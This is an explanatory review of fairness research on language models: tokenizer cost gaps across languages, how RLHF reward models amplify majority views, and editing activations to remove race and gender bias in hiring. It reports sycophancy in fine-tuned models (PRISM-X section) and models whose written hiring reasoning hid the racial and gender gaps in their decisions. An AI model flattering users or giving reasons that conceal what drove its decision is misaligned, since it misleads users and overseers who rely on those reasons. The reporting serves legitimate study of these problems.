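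In a test with 30 real languages and a vocabulary of 128,000, the method reduced the Gini coefficient of token counts from 0.064 to 0.007, where 0 means every language needs the same number of tokens. Overall compression did not get worse, but the test gave all 30 languages equal weight, so compression could still be worse for a company whose customers mostly write in English.

Foroutan and colleagues also trained language models with three billion parameters to check whether accuracy suffered. They used a hybrid version in which ordinary BPE chooses the first half of the merges. Accuracy rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in 6, mostly by less than the margin of error. This is weak evidence that the method preserves accuracy, because the models performed too poorly for the test to reveal much. In Bengali, for example, the model with the ordinary tokenizer did no better than guessing.

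Two of the same researchers later found that parity-aware BPE can make models worse. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared models that differed only in their tokenizer, scoring them in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of new text. Lower is better. Switching from ordinary to parity-aware BPE raised the average score over 31 languages by 0.020, which is about 17 times the usual variation between seeds and roughly half the increase from training the tokenizer on English alone. In a separate comparison, a hybrid version scored 0.008 lower than the basic parity-aware one, which may partly explain why the earlier study found no harm.

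A company that does not want to retrain its model could keep its tokenizer and bill by a fairer count. Petrov and colleagues point out that this would fix prices but not the slower responses or the smaller usable context.

### Bytes, patches and new encodings

Some models have no learned vocabulary and read bytes directly. For one such model, ByT5, premiums range from 0.87 for Cantonese to 3.94 for Shan. The highest premium is far below the 15 seen with other tokenizers, but a gap remains because UTF-8 uses more bytes for the same content in some languages than in others.

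Reading bytes also makes every text longer. An ordinary tokenizer fits about 4.6 bytes of English into a token, so a byte model processes about 4.6 times as many units. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compared English models trained with equal compute budgets. At every budget, models that read single characters, which in English are nearly always single bytes, did worse than models that used BPE. At the largest budget, they scored 0.903 bits per byte, against 0.848 for BPE.

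The Byte Latent Transformer avoids much of this extra computation by grouping bytes into patches inside the model. It starts a new patch wherever the next byte is hard to predict. An encoder combines the bytes in each patch, the main network processes the patches, and a decoder turns the results back into bytes. Designers can lengthen the patches by raising the level of uncertainty needed to start a new one.

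Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate models of this kind for six languages to find the best patch length for each. It was 3.7 bytes for English and 8.1 for Hindi, which takes about 2.6 times as many bytes to write the same text. At those lengths, Hindi would take about 1.2 times as many patches as English (2.6 × 3.7 ÷ 8.1). Popular tokenizers cut Hindi into much smaller pieces than this. But patches longer than the best length made the models worse, so forcing every language to use exactly the same number of patches could reduce quality. The best lengths might also be different in a single model for all six languages.

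Other researchers want to replace UTF-8. Arnett and colleagues describe an encoding that uses the same number of units for every character. This removes the disadvantage for scripts that take three bytes per character in UTF-8, but languages also differ in how many characters they need to say the same thing. If each character counts as one token, Chinese takes about a third as many tokens as English, and Shan 1.4 times as many. Another encoding, MYTE, gives short codes to meaningful parts of words. It makes encoded lengths considerably more equal across languages, but it requires a dictionary of those parts.

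### Does equal length bring equal quality?

A model that costs little to use in a language can still perform poorly in it. Evidence on whether shorter token sequences improve quality is mixed, largely because tokenization also changes how much text a model is trained on. Developers usually fix the number of training tokens, so if a language takes more tokens per sentence, the model trains on fewer sentences.

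Meister and colleagues ran the largest controlled test, with 54 tokenizers and 31 languages. Some of their results suggest that tokenizers matter a good deal. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made the model worse at that language in all 31 cases, and languages with little training text were the most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. But when a tokenizer left out a language, the model was also typically trained on about 18% less text in that language.

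Other results suggest that the amount of text matters more. When the researchers gave the languages with the least text the largest shares of the tokenizer's training data, the model did worse on those languages. Tamil got the largest share, and its score worsened the most, by 0.267 bits per byte. The researchers suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what all the new tokens meant. When the model was trained on new text throughout instead of repeating the same documents two or three times, Tamil's score worsened by about half as much.

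They also found that tokenizers that compressed a language better tended to produce better models for it. After they adjusted for how much text each model was trained on, that link was statistically significant under only one of four adjustment methods. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether compression helps.

In the experiment, the language of the test text accounted for 99.4% of the variation in scores. Much of this probably comes from how the scores are measured, so it does not necessarily mean that the tokenizer had almost no effect. A Bengali sentence in the test takes 356 bytes on average and its German translation takes 159, so the same information is spread over more bytes and the Bengali score looks better.

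A smaller experiment also suggests that the amount of training text matters. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares two models, one trained with a faulty tokenizer for Nepali and English and the other with the fault fixed. The fix made English take about 2% more tokens, but the model's English improved by 1.84%. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, but those tokens covered more text with the fixed tokenizer.

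Language models usually do worse in languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many parts. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) found that this gap largely disappeared among models whose training data was adjusted for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content, so that a language needing three times as many bytes as English got three times as many. This weakens the explanation that tokenizers cause the gap by cutting words badly. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) objects that those models also differed from earlier ones in vocabulary size, training data and choice of languages, any of which might have closed the gap.

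Small differences in token counts are a poor guide to quality. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, the model whose tokenizer split words least had the lowest score, but the tokenizers differed by only about 10% and the models differed in many other ways. Needing 5 or 10 times as many tokens is more likely to matter, because it can reduce both how much text a model reads in training and how much text a user can give it.

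For a language with little written material, a better tokenizer would mainly make the model cheaper and faster to use. Improving the model's answers would probably take more text in that language. *TokEval* (2026), which presents software for evaluating tokenizers, warns that its fairness scores measure cost, not how well a model handles each language.

Cultural bias is a separate problem from tokenization. DeepSeek's tokenizer uses slightly fewer tokens for Chinese than for English, but a model that uses it could still answer a question in Chinese about weddings as if the couple were American. Changing the tokenizer would do little to fix this, because a model learns such assumptions from its training texts and from the people whose preferences it is trained to satisfy.

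## Reward models that average people who disagree

Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and those people often disagree. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices to score any answer, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model normally has no information about who made each choice, so it gives each answer a single score for everybody. If 60% of raters hold one view and 40% hold another, the finished model can express the majority's view almost every time.

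### How 60% becomes 98%

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, r₁ and r₂:

P(1 beats 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Training minimises the average of −log P over the choices raters made, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to each choice. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer answer 1 and 40% always prefer answer 2. The loss is lowest when the predicted chance is also 60%, which means

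r₁ − r₂ = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

The next stage adjusts the language model's probabilities, π, to

maximise over π: average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the language model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved away from it. The penalty, weighted by β, discourages the model from drifting towards odd answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. If training finds the exact optimum, the probability of answer y is

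π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for answer 1 by the formula for answer 2 gives the odds:

π(1) / π(2) = [π_ref(1) / π_ref(2)] × 1.5^(1/β)

With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the odds of answer 1 after training are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer 1 about 98% of the time. The table shows answer 1's share after training for other starting odds and penalties.

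| Answer 1's share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

In the top row, the amplification comes entirely from a penalty weight (β) below 1, which magnifies the difference in reward. At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. The calculation also assumes that only two answers are possible, that nobody rescales the rewards, and that training runs to the optimum. In practice, developers often stop training earlier.

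The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale of quality. If that were true, amplifying the majority's preference would be a good thing. When 40% of raters carelessly pick the wrong answer to a sum, the language model should still give the right one nearly every time. But the data look exactly the same when 40% of raters sincerely disagree with the rest about abortion, so the Bradley-Terry model treats their views as noise too.

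The lower rows show a different problem, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse in detail in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The starting model's odds multiply the result, so a skewed starting model leads to a skewed language model even if the reward model perfectly represents the raters. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model practically never gives one of the answers. They sampled pairs of answers from two small language models and found that the starting model very often gave nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair.

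They suspect this is partly because longer answers are less probable, since every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. That makes the result less alarming for opinions. A model can express one opinion in thousands of ways, so one text can be far more probable than another even when the views they express are about equally probable.

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, −log π(y). The optimal probability of each answer is then proportional to e^(r(y)), which gives 60/40 in the example whatever the starting odds. The basic version made one of the models write gibberish, because it left some probability for the huge number of meaningless texts. A modified version applies the new term only to answers to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability. It brought the two models' preferences 29% and 41% closer to the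 reward model's, as measured by KL divergence. They compared the models with the reward model, not with people, so any error in the reward model would remain.

### A voting rule nobody chose

With more than two answers, averaging does not always favour the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that with unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, the learned rewards rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Up to a rescaling, it is

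Borda(a) = average, over the other answers b, of P(a beats b)

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. An answer's count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other two. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its count is 0.6. B loses to A but beats C with every rater, so its count is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7, and C's is 0.2. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to B.

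*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head-to-head. In the example, the minority gets its favourite answer only because the developers included C, which nobody ranks first. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie, because if the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

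Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

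The same paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking people for numerical ratings would help, but one person's 90 may not mean the same as another's. A system that gave great weight to strong feelings would also favor people with the most extreme views.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. A wide range suggests that people judge the answer by different standards. They tested this on comparisons in which half the raters had chosen the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one, with no labels showing which standard each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in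 judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The raters were following two different sets of instructions, so the test is only indirect evidence that the method would protect a minority with different values.

### Whose views models express

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) published the best-known measurement of language models' opinions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared the probabilities of the models' answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match.

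OpenAI's davinci, trained only to predict text, was about equally similar to conservatives (0.773) and liberals (0.774). The scores for text-davinci-003, which was also trained on human feedback, were 0.683 and 0.721, making it less similar to both groups, especially conservatives. It also gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, which is the kind of exaggeration the formula predicts. Other differences between the two models might also explain the change. Although text-davinci-003 was generally liberal, it expressed conservative views on religion. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually made it modestly more similar to that group.

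A controlled experiment gives better evidence that training exaggerates majorities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took poll questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three language models on sets of answers in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. On questions that the training data covered, every training method they tried produced models that were more one-sided than the data. The effect remained when they used each model's full probabilities instead of counting only its most likely answer.

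The penalty in RLHF cannot be the only cause of the exaggeration, because one of these methods only imitated example answers and used neither a reward nor that penalty. The methods that ended with reinforcement learning exaggerated less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

When a model already leaned one way, a second round of imitation on balanced answers removed the lean. Balanced data had little effect with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and the models stayed close to where they started. DPO brought a strongly Democratic-leaning model back to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers in the new data were Republican.

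Recent studies of cultural values also find that models are less varied than people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as for travel tips. The answers ranged from secular to traditional, and from stressing self-expression to stressing physical and economic security. Preferences varied widely within every country. In English, all 21 language models tested gave almost entirely secular and self-expressive answers, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi.

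The language of a prompt also affects models' political answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured where models' neutral point lay on 14 topics and found that it shifted with the language, though no language leaned consistently one way across topics. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites several studies in which models leaned left or towards Western values, but warns that many evaluations cover a narrow range of people.

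### Values from before the feedback

Some of a reward model's values come from the text its underlying language model was trained on before anyone collected feedback. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons, the Llama version's highest-scoring answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma version's was "Love".

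They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons, but that many did not remove most of the difference between either family and a third, Qwen. Another team's reward models, trained with a method designed to preserve more of the original language model, still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons.

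One-word answers are a narrow test of values, though earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers. If the result holds more generally, the choice of starting model affects the outcome both through π_ref in the formula and through the reward itself. Even a perfectly representative panel of raters would not remove either effect.

### Training for the least satisfied group

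Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the idea behind group DRO to rewards. They give each group u its own reward, r_u, and look for the language model that does best for the least satisfied group:

maximise over π: (min over groups u of average r_u) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Since developers seldom know which group a rater belongs to, the method sorts the raters itself:

1. Start with one reward model for each group.
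2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward, adjust the language model to raise it, and repeat.

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters with different tastes. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices as one group increasingly outnumbered the other. The last two columns show how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained language model's answers to the original model's.

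| Training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

With a 2:1 majority, the single reward model was already no better than chance at predicting the minority's choices. The evidence that the max-min model helps is weaker. It seems to have been trained on equal numbers from both groups, so the fair comparison is with equal training in the first row, over which it gains 1.5 and 8 points. On two other pairs of groups, it gained between 0.8 and 2.9 points over equal training. Each test used 50 prompts, so even the 8-point gain is a difference of four answers.

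Max-min training works best when one answer can please everybody. In another of the paper's experiments, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short.

When the groups want incompatible things, their sizes don't affect the method's result. In the 60/40 example, suppose each group gets a reward of 1 for its preferred answer and 0 for the other. The worst-off group's average reward is highest when the model gives each answer half the time, even if the split were 99 to 1. A third answer that presents both views would do better than this mix if each group valued it at more than 0.5, so the method can favour compromise where one exists.

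Deciding which group is worst off is also technically difficult, because Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether one group is less satisfied than another, and the developers have to assume a common scale.

Sorting raters into groups also takes several choices from each person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that unlabelled users can't be clustered if each gives as little as one comparison. Other methods learn a separate reward for each person. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), they usually describe each person as a mixture of a few shared components and can estimate that mixture from a handful of choices.

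### More varied raters and more varied answers

A simpler remedy is to ask a wider range of people. One widely used set of comparisons came from just 115 raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. The researchers encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects, and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. All the participants spoke English, and the sample still had too many white, Western and educated people.

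Recruiting a wider range of people helps little if the answers they choose from are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but if all four candidate replies are secular, people's choices can't show that some wanted a religious one. When models generated four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

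To test whether this mattered, they used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose the answers that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. Language models fine-tuned on the original PRISM answers hardly moved towards that value, and GPT-4o preferred them to the same models before fine-tuning only about half the time. When the models were fine-tuned on the more varied answers, GPT-4o preferred them 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results, the test shows that varied answers make a preference learnable but doesn't show whether users were happier. The researchers then used the technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English.

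*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pooling everyone's preferences can work better than the theory implies. In this follow-up, 530 of the PRISM participants returned two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred a model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings to the generic version, but a model that also adapted to each person's own ratings was only slightly better than the pooled one.

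One possible reason is that people with different tastes ask different questions, so a pooled model can learn to suit the question. The personalised model also had little data to learn from, because the typical PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, often between similar answers. Both fine-tuned models were more sycophantic than the generic one and more likely to act like a friend. People favoured this behaviour in short conversations, though it may be bad for them in the long run.

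### Which disagreements to preserve

When people are divided into groups, the averaging happens within each group instead. A reward model for France would still average French people who disagree, and Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within every country they surveyed. Liu and colleagues represented each group by its majority answer and acknowledged that this hides differences among its members. Language models can also understate the variety within a group when they simulate surveys, according to work cited in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026).

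Tailoring a reward model to a group can turn a statistical tendency into a stereotype. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) proposes reward models for individual countries and removes the training pairs on which a country's preferences agree with global ones. This concentrates training on the country's distinctive preferences, but it could also exaggerate how much people there differ from people elsewhere. The method gives less weight to divergent preferences, which may limit the exaggeration.

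Participants in PRISM-X were more comfortable with systems that asked for their preferences than with ones that inferred them from demographics. Asking avoids guessing from someone's nationality or age, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that steerable models could still create echo chambers. Tailoring may also work better for some people than for others. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models to reproduce the opinions of individual politicians, parties and voters, and found that the models did consistently worse for those in the centre and on the right.

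A model should not reproduce every disagreement in proportion to how many people hold each view. If 40% of raters wrongly believed that a vaccine caused autism, a model that reproduced raters' views in proportion would repeat the claim to 40% of users. Santurkar and colleagues make a similar point about racist views, which a model could match only by expressing them. Amplifying the majority view does no harm when the majority is right. When the majority is wrong, neither amplification nor a proportional split will produce the correct answer.

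*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three kinds of pluralism that suit different questions. An Overton-pluralist model presents the range of reasonable answers, which seems right for a question about tax policy. A steerable model adopts the perspective the user asks for, such as when someone wants help with a sermon. A distributional model gives each answer as often as the population would, which is useful for simulating a survey but strange for a single user, who gets one view at random.

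Somebody has to decide which questions have several reasonable answers. Collective Constitutional AI, which the same paper describes, gives the public part of this decision by basing a model's written principles on public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests such as maths. The participants must also have disagreed, so the organisers still needed a rule for combining their views, but they could choose it openly and explain it.

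## Hiring: removing race and gender from a model's internal representations

Training on human preferences may also have changed which job applicants language models favour. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call invented applicants for a phone interview. The applicants came in pairs that differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Models from 2024 or later had either no significant gap or one that favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of these newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that training done after a model has learned to predict text reversed the bias, but they compared only finished models, so they couldn't test this.

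An employer presumably wants neither kind of gap. It could tell the model to ignore race and gender, or it could edit the model's internal representations of them. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried both in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. The instructions stopped working once the prompts looked more like a real employer's, but the editing still worked.

### Gaps that a simple test missed

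Karvonen and Marks took 111 résumés of information technology workers and varied the names and pronouns on each one to signal different races and genders. They used a language model to decide whether to interview each candidate. The rest of the résumé stayed the same, so a consistent difference in interview rates must come from the name and pronouns. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. One forbade discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

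With a simple prompt, the gaps were below 2 points in all four open models tested. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. When the prompt included Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gap was 12 points. Every gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

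The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gaps. The gaps also appeared with a description of Palantir.

Asking the three commercial models to write down their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasons never mentioned race or gender, so someone who checked only the reasons would not have noticed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience, and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated format and mostly government and military work.

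The résumés came from one field, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions. Newer models may also behave differently. Gao and colleagues found no significant race or gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. However, their prompts had no culture description or top-10% rule, so their test is closer to the kind that missed the gaps in 2025.

### Moving activations to a neutral value

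As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race and another for gender in each layer, and edited the activations as follows:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
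2. Subtract r₋ from r₊, divide each number by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the neutral value b, halfway between the two averages along u: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the neutral value:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The product v·u measures how far v lies along u, so the bracketed quantity is v's distance from neutral along u. To remove both race and gender, the method subtracts one such term for each, at every token in every layer.

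Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which vary equally, and that their invented averages are (8, 9) for White names and (2, 1) for Black names. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, and dividing by that length gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 12 and 2 along u, so their midpoint, b, is 7. The table shows the same résumé under two names.

| | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
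| Activation v | (12, 6) | (6, −2) |
| Position along u | 12 | 2 |
| Distance from neutral | 5 | −5 |
| Change | (−3, −4) | (+3, +4) |
| Edited activation v′ | (9, 2) | (9, 2) |

The two versions are now identical, so the model has to treat them the same way. The résumé still differs from the midpoint of the two averages, (5, 5), because the remaining difference is at right angles to u and the edit doesn't affect it. But the edit removes everything along u, whatever its source, so if long experience also pushed activations in that direction, the edit would erase some of the information about the candidate's experience.

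Editing reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. The researchers could edit only the four open models, because customers of GPT-4o or Claude cannot access those models' activations. An employer would not need to know its applicants' race to use this method, because the directions come from invented scenarios.

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the position along u to zero instead of the neutral value left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

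The edit also changed how many people the models would interview. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral Small's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Correcting the bias is unlikely to explain Gemma's increase, although Karvonen and Marks attribute both changes mainly to that. Raising every candidate to the most favoured group's rate would add roughly half the race gap plus half the gender gap. Even with the largest gaps they found in any model, that would add about 12 points, less than Gemma's increase of 13.5. The edit probably changed something besides race and gender, so an employer would have to set its cutoff again afterwards.

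### Adversarial debiasing and LEACE

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, removed group information during training instead, with a second network as an opponent. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested a version of this idea on tweets. An encoder h turns a text x into features, and a classifier c uses them to predict the label y. The opponent, called the adversary a, tries to predict the protected attribute z from the same features. The adversary minimises its own loss, L(a(h(x)), z), while the encoder and classifier minimise

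L(c(h(x)), y) − λ × L(a(h(x)), z)

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's total loss falls as the adversary's loss rises. Suppose λ is 1 and one encoder has a task loss of 0.30 and an adversary loss of 0.20, for a total of 0.10. Another has a task loss of 0.35, but its adversary can only guess, so the adversary loss is 0.69 and the total is −0.34. Training favors the second encoder because its total is lower, even though it is slightly worse at the task.

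In practice, engineers put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. The same training step then trains the adversary to predict the attribute and the encoder to make it harder to predict.

Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative. Without adversarial training, a separate classifier could recover the author's race from the encoder's features 64.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The race labels were estimates based on the author's language and location.) With adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the level of guessing. But the encoder had learned to defeat that one adversary without removing all the information about race. A new classifier of the same design, trained after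 the encoder was finished, reached 56.0%, and 63.1% on a second task.

Stronger adversaries reduced the leak but did not stop it. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) proves that a later adversarial method leaks nothing, but only under certain conditions. In the student models discussed earlier, adversarial training did not narrow any gap without reducing accuracy.

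Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs no adversary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear classifier, which scores an example by a weighted sum of its features, can learn nothing about a group exactly when every group has the same average features. More precisely, it cannot achieve a lower loss than a classifier that gives everybody the same score, for any convex loss. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible, as measured by mean squared distance:

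r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W whitens the features, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts that part from x.

The edit that Karvonen and Marks used is similar but has no such guarantee. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a direction is the same as LEACE when the activations already have an average of zero, equal variances and no correlations, but real activations don't meet these conditions. In the two-number example, suppose the standard deviations were 6 and 8 instead of equal. Dividing the difference between the group averages, (6, 8), by them gives (1, 1), so u becomes (0.71, 0.71). The edit then removes (7, 7) from the original difference, leaving a difference of (−1, 1) that a linear classifier could detect. The evidence for this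 edit is therefore the smaller gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured.

### Equal averages can still reveal the group

Even LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a feature is 0 for everyone in group A, −1 for half of group B, and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so the best-fitting linear classifier ignores the feature. But checking whether the feature is 0 correctly identifies everyone's group.

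*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase one attribute at a time from the features that four image networks computed for CelebA photographs. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A low score from one kind of probe, such as the gender probes on the fairer face recognition network, is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

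This is a serious failure for someone who publishes medical data and wants to hide patients' attributes. It matters less in hiring, where the concern is whether the model uses the remaining information, and the edited models' decisions showed only small gaps between groups. But a language model's layers are non-linear, so they could in principle use what a linear edit leaves behind. The small gaps are good evidence for the Meta and General Motors prompts that were tested, but weaker evidence that gaps would stay small with another employer's prompt.

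### Names, colleges and choice of words

Deleting the name from a résumé is a much simpler remedy. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models given Japanese résumés favoured women, even when told to disregard gender. Deleting the name removed nearly all of that preference.

Even without a name, a résumé can reveal which group a candidate belongs to. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit mostly removed this gap too, although the researchers had derived the direction for race from other signals. This is the best evidence that editing can reduce bias that remains after names are deleted.

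The colleges differ in other ways, such as prestige. Karvonen and Marks argue that race must contribute to the gap because removing the race direction shrinks it. Their argument is reasonable, but the change in Gemma's acceptance rate suggests that the edit affects more than race and gender.

Gendered wording is a harder case. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compared male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in added descriptions that fit gender stereotypes, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. A model can therefore favour women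 for interviews and men for pay, so an audit of one decision may miss a gap in another.

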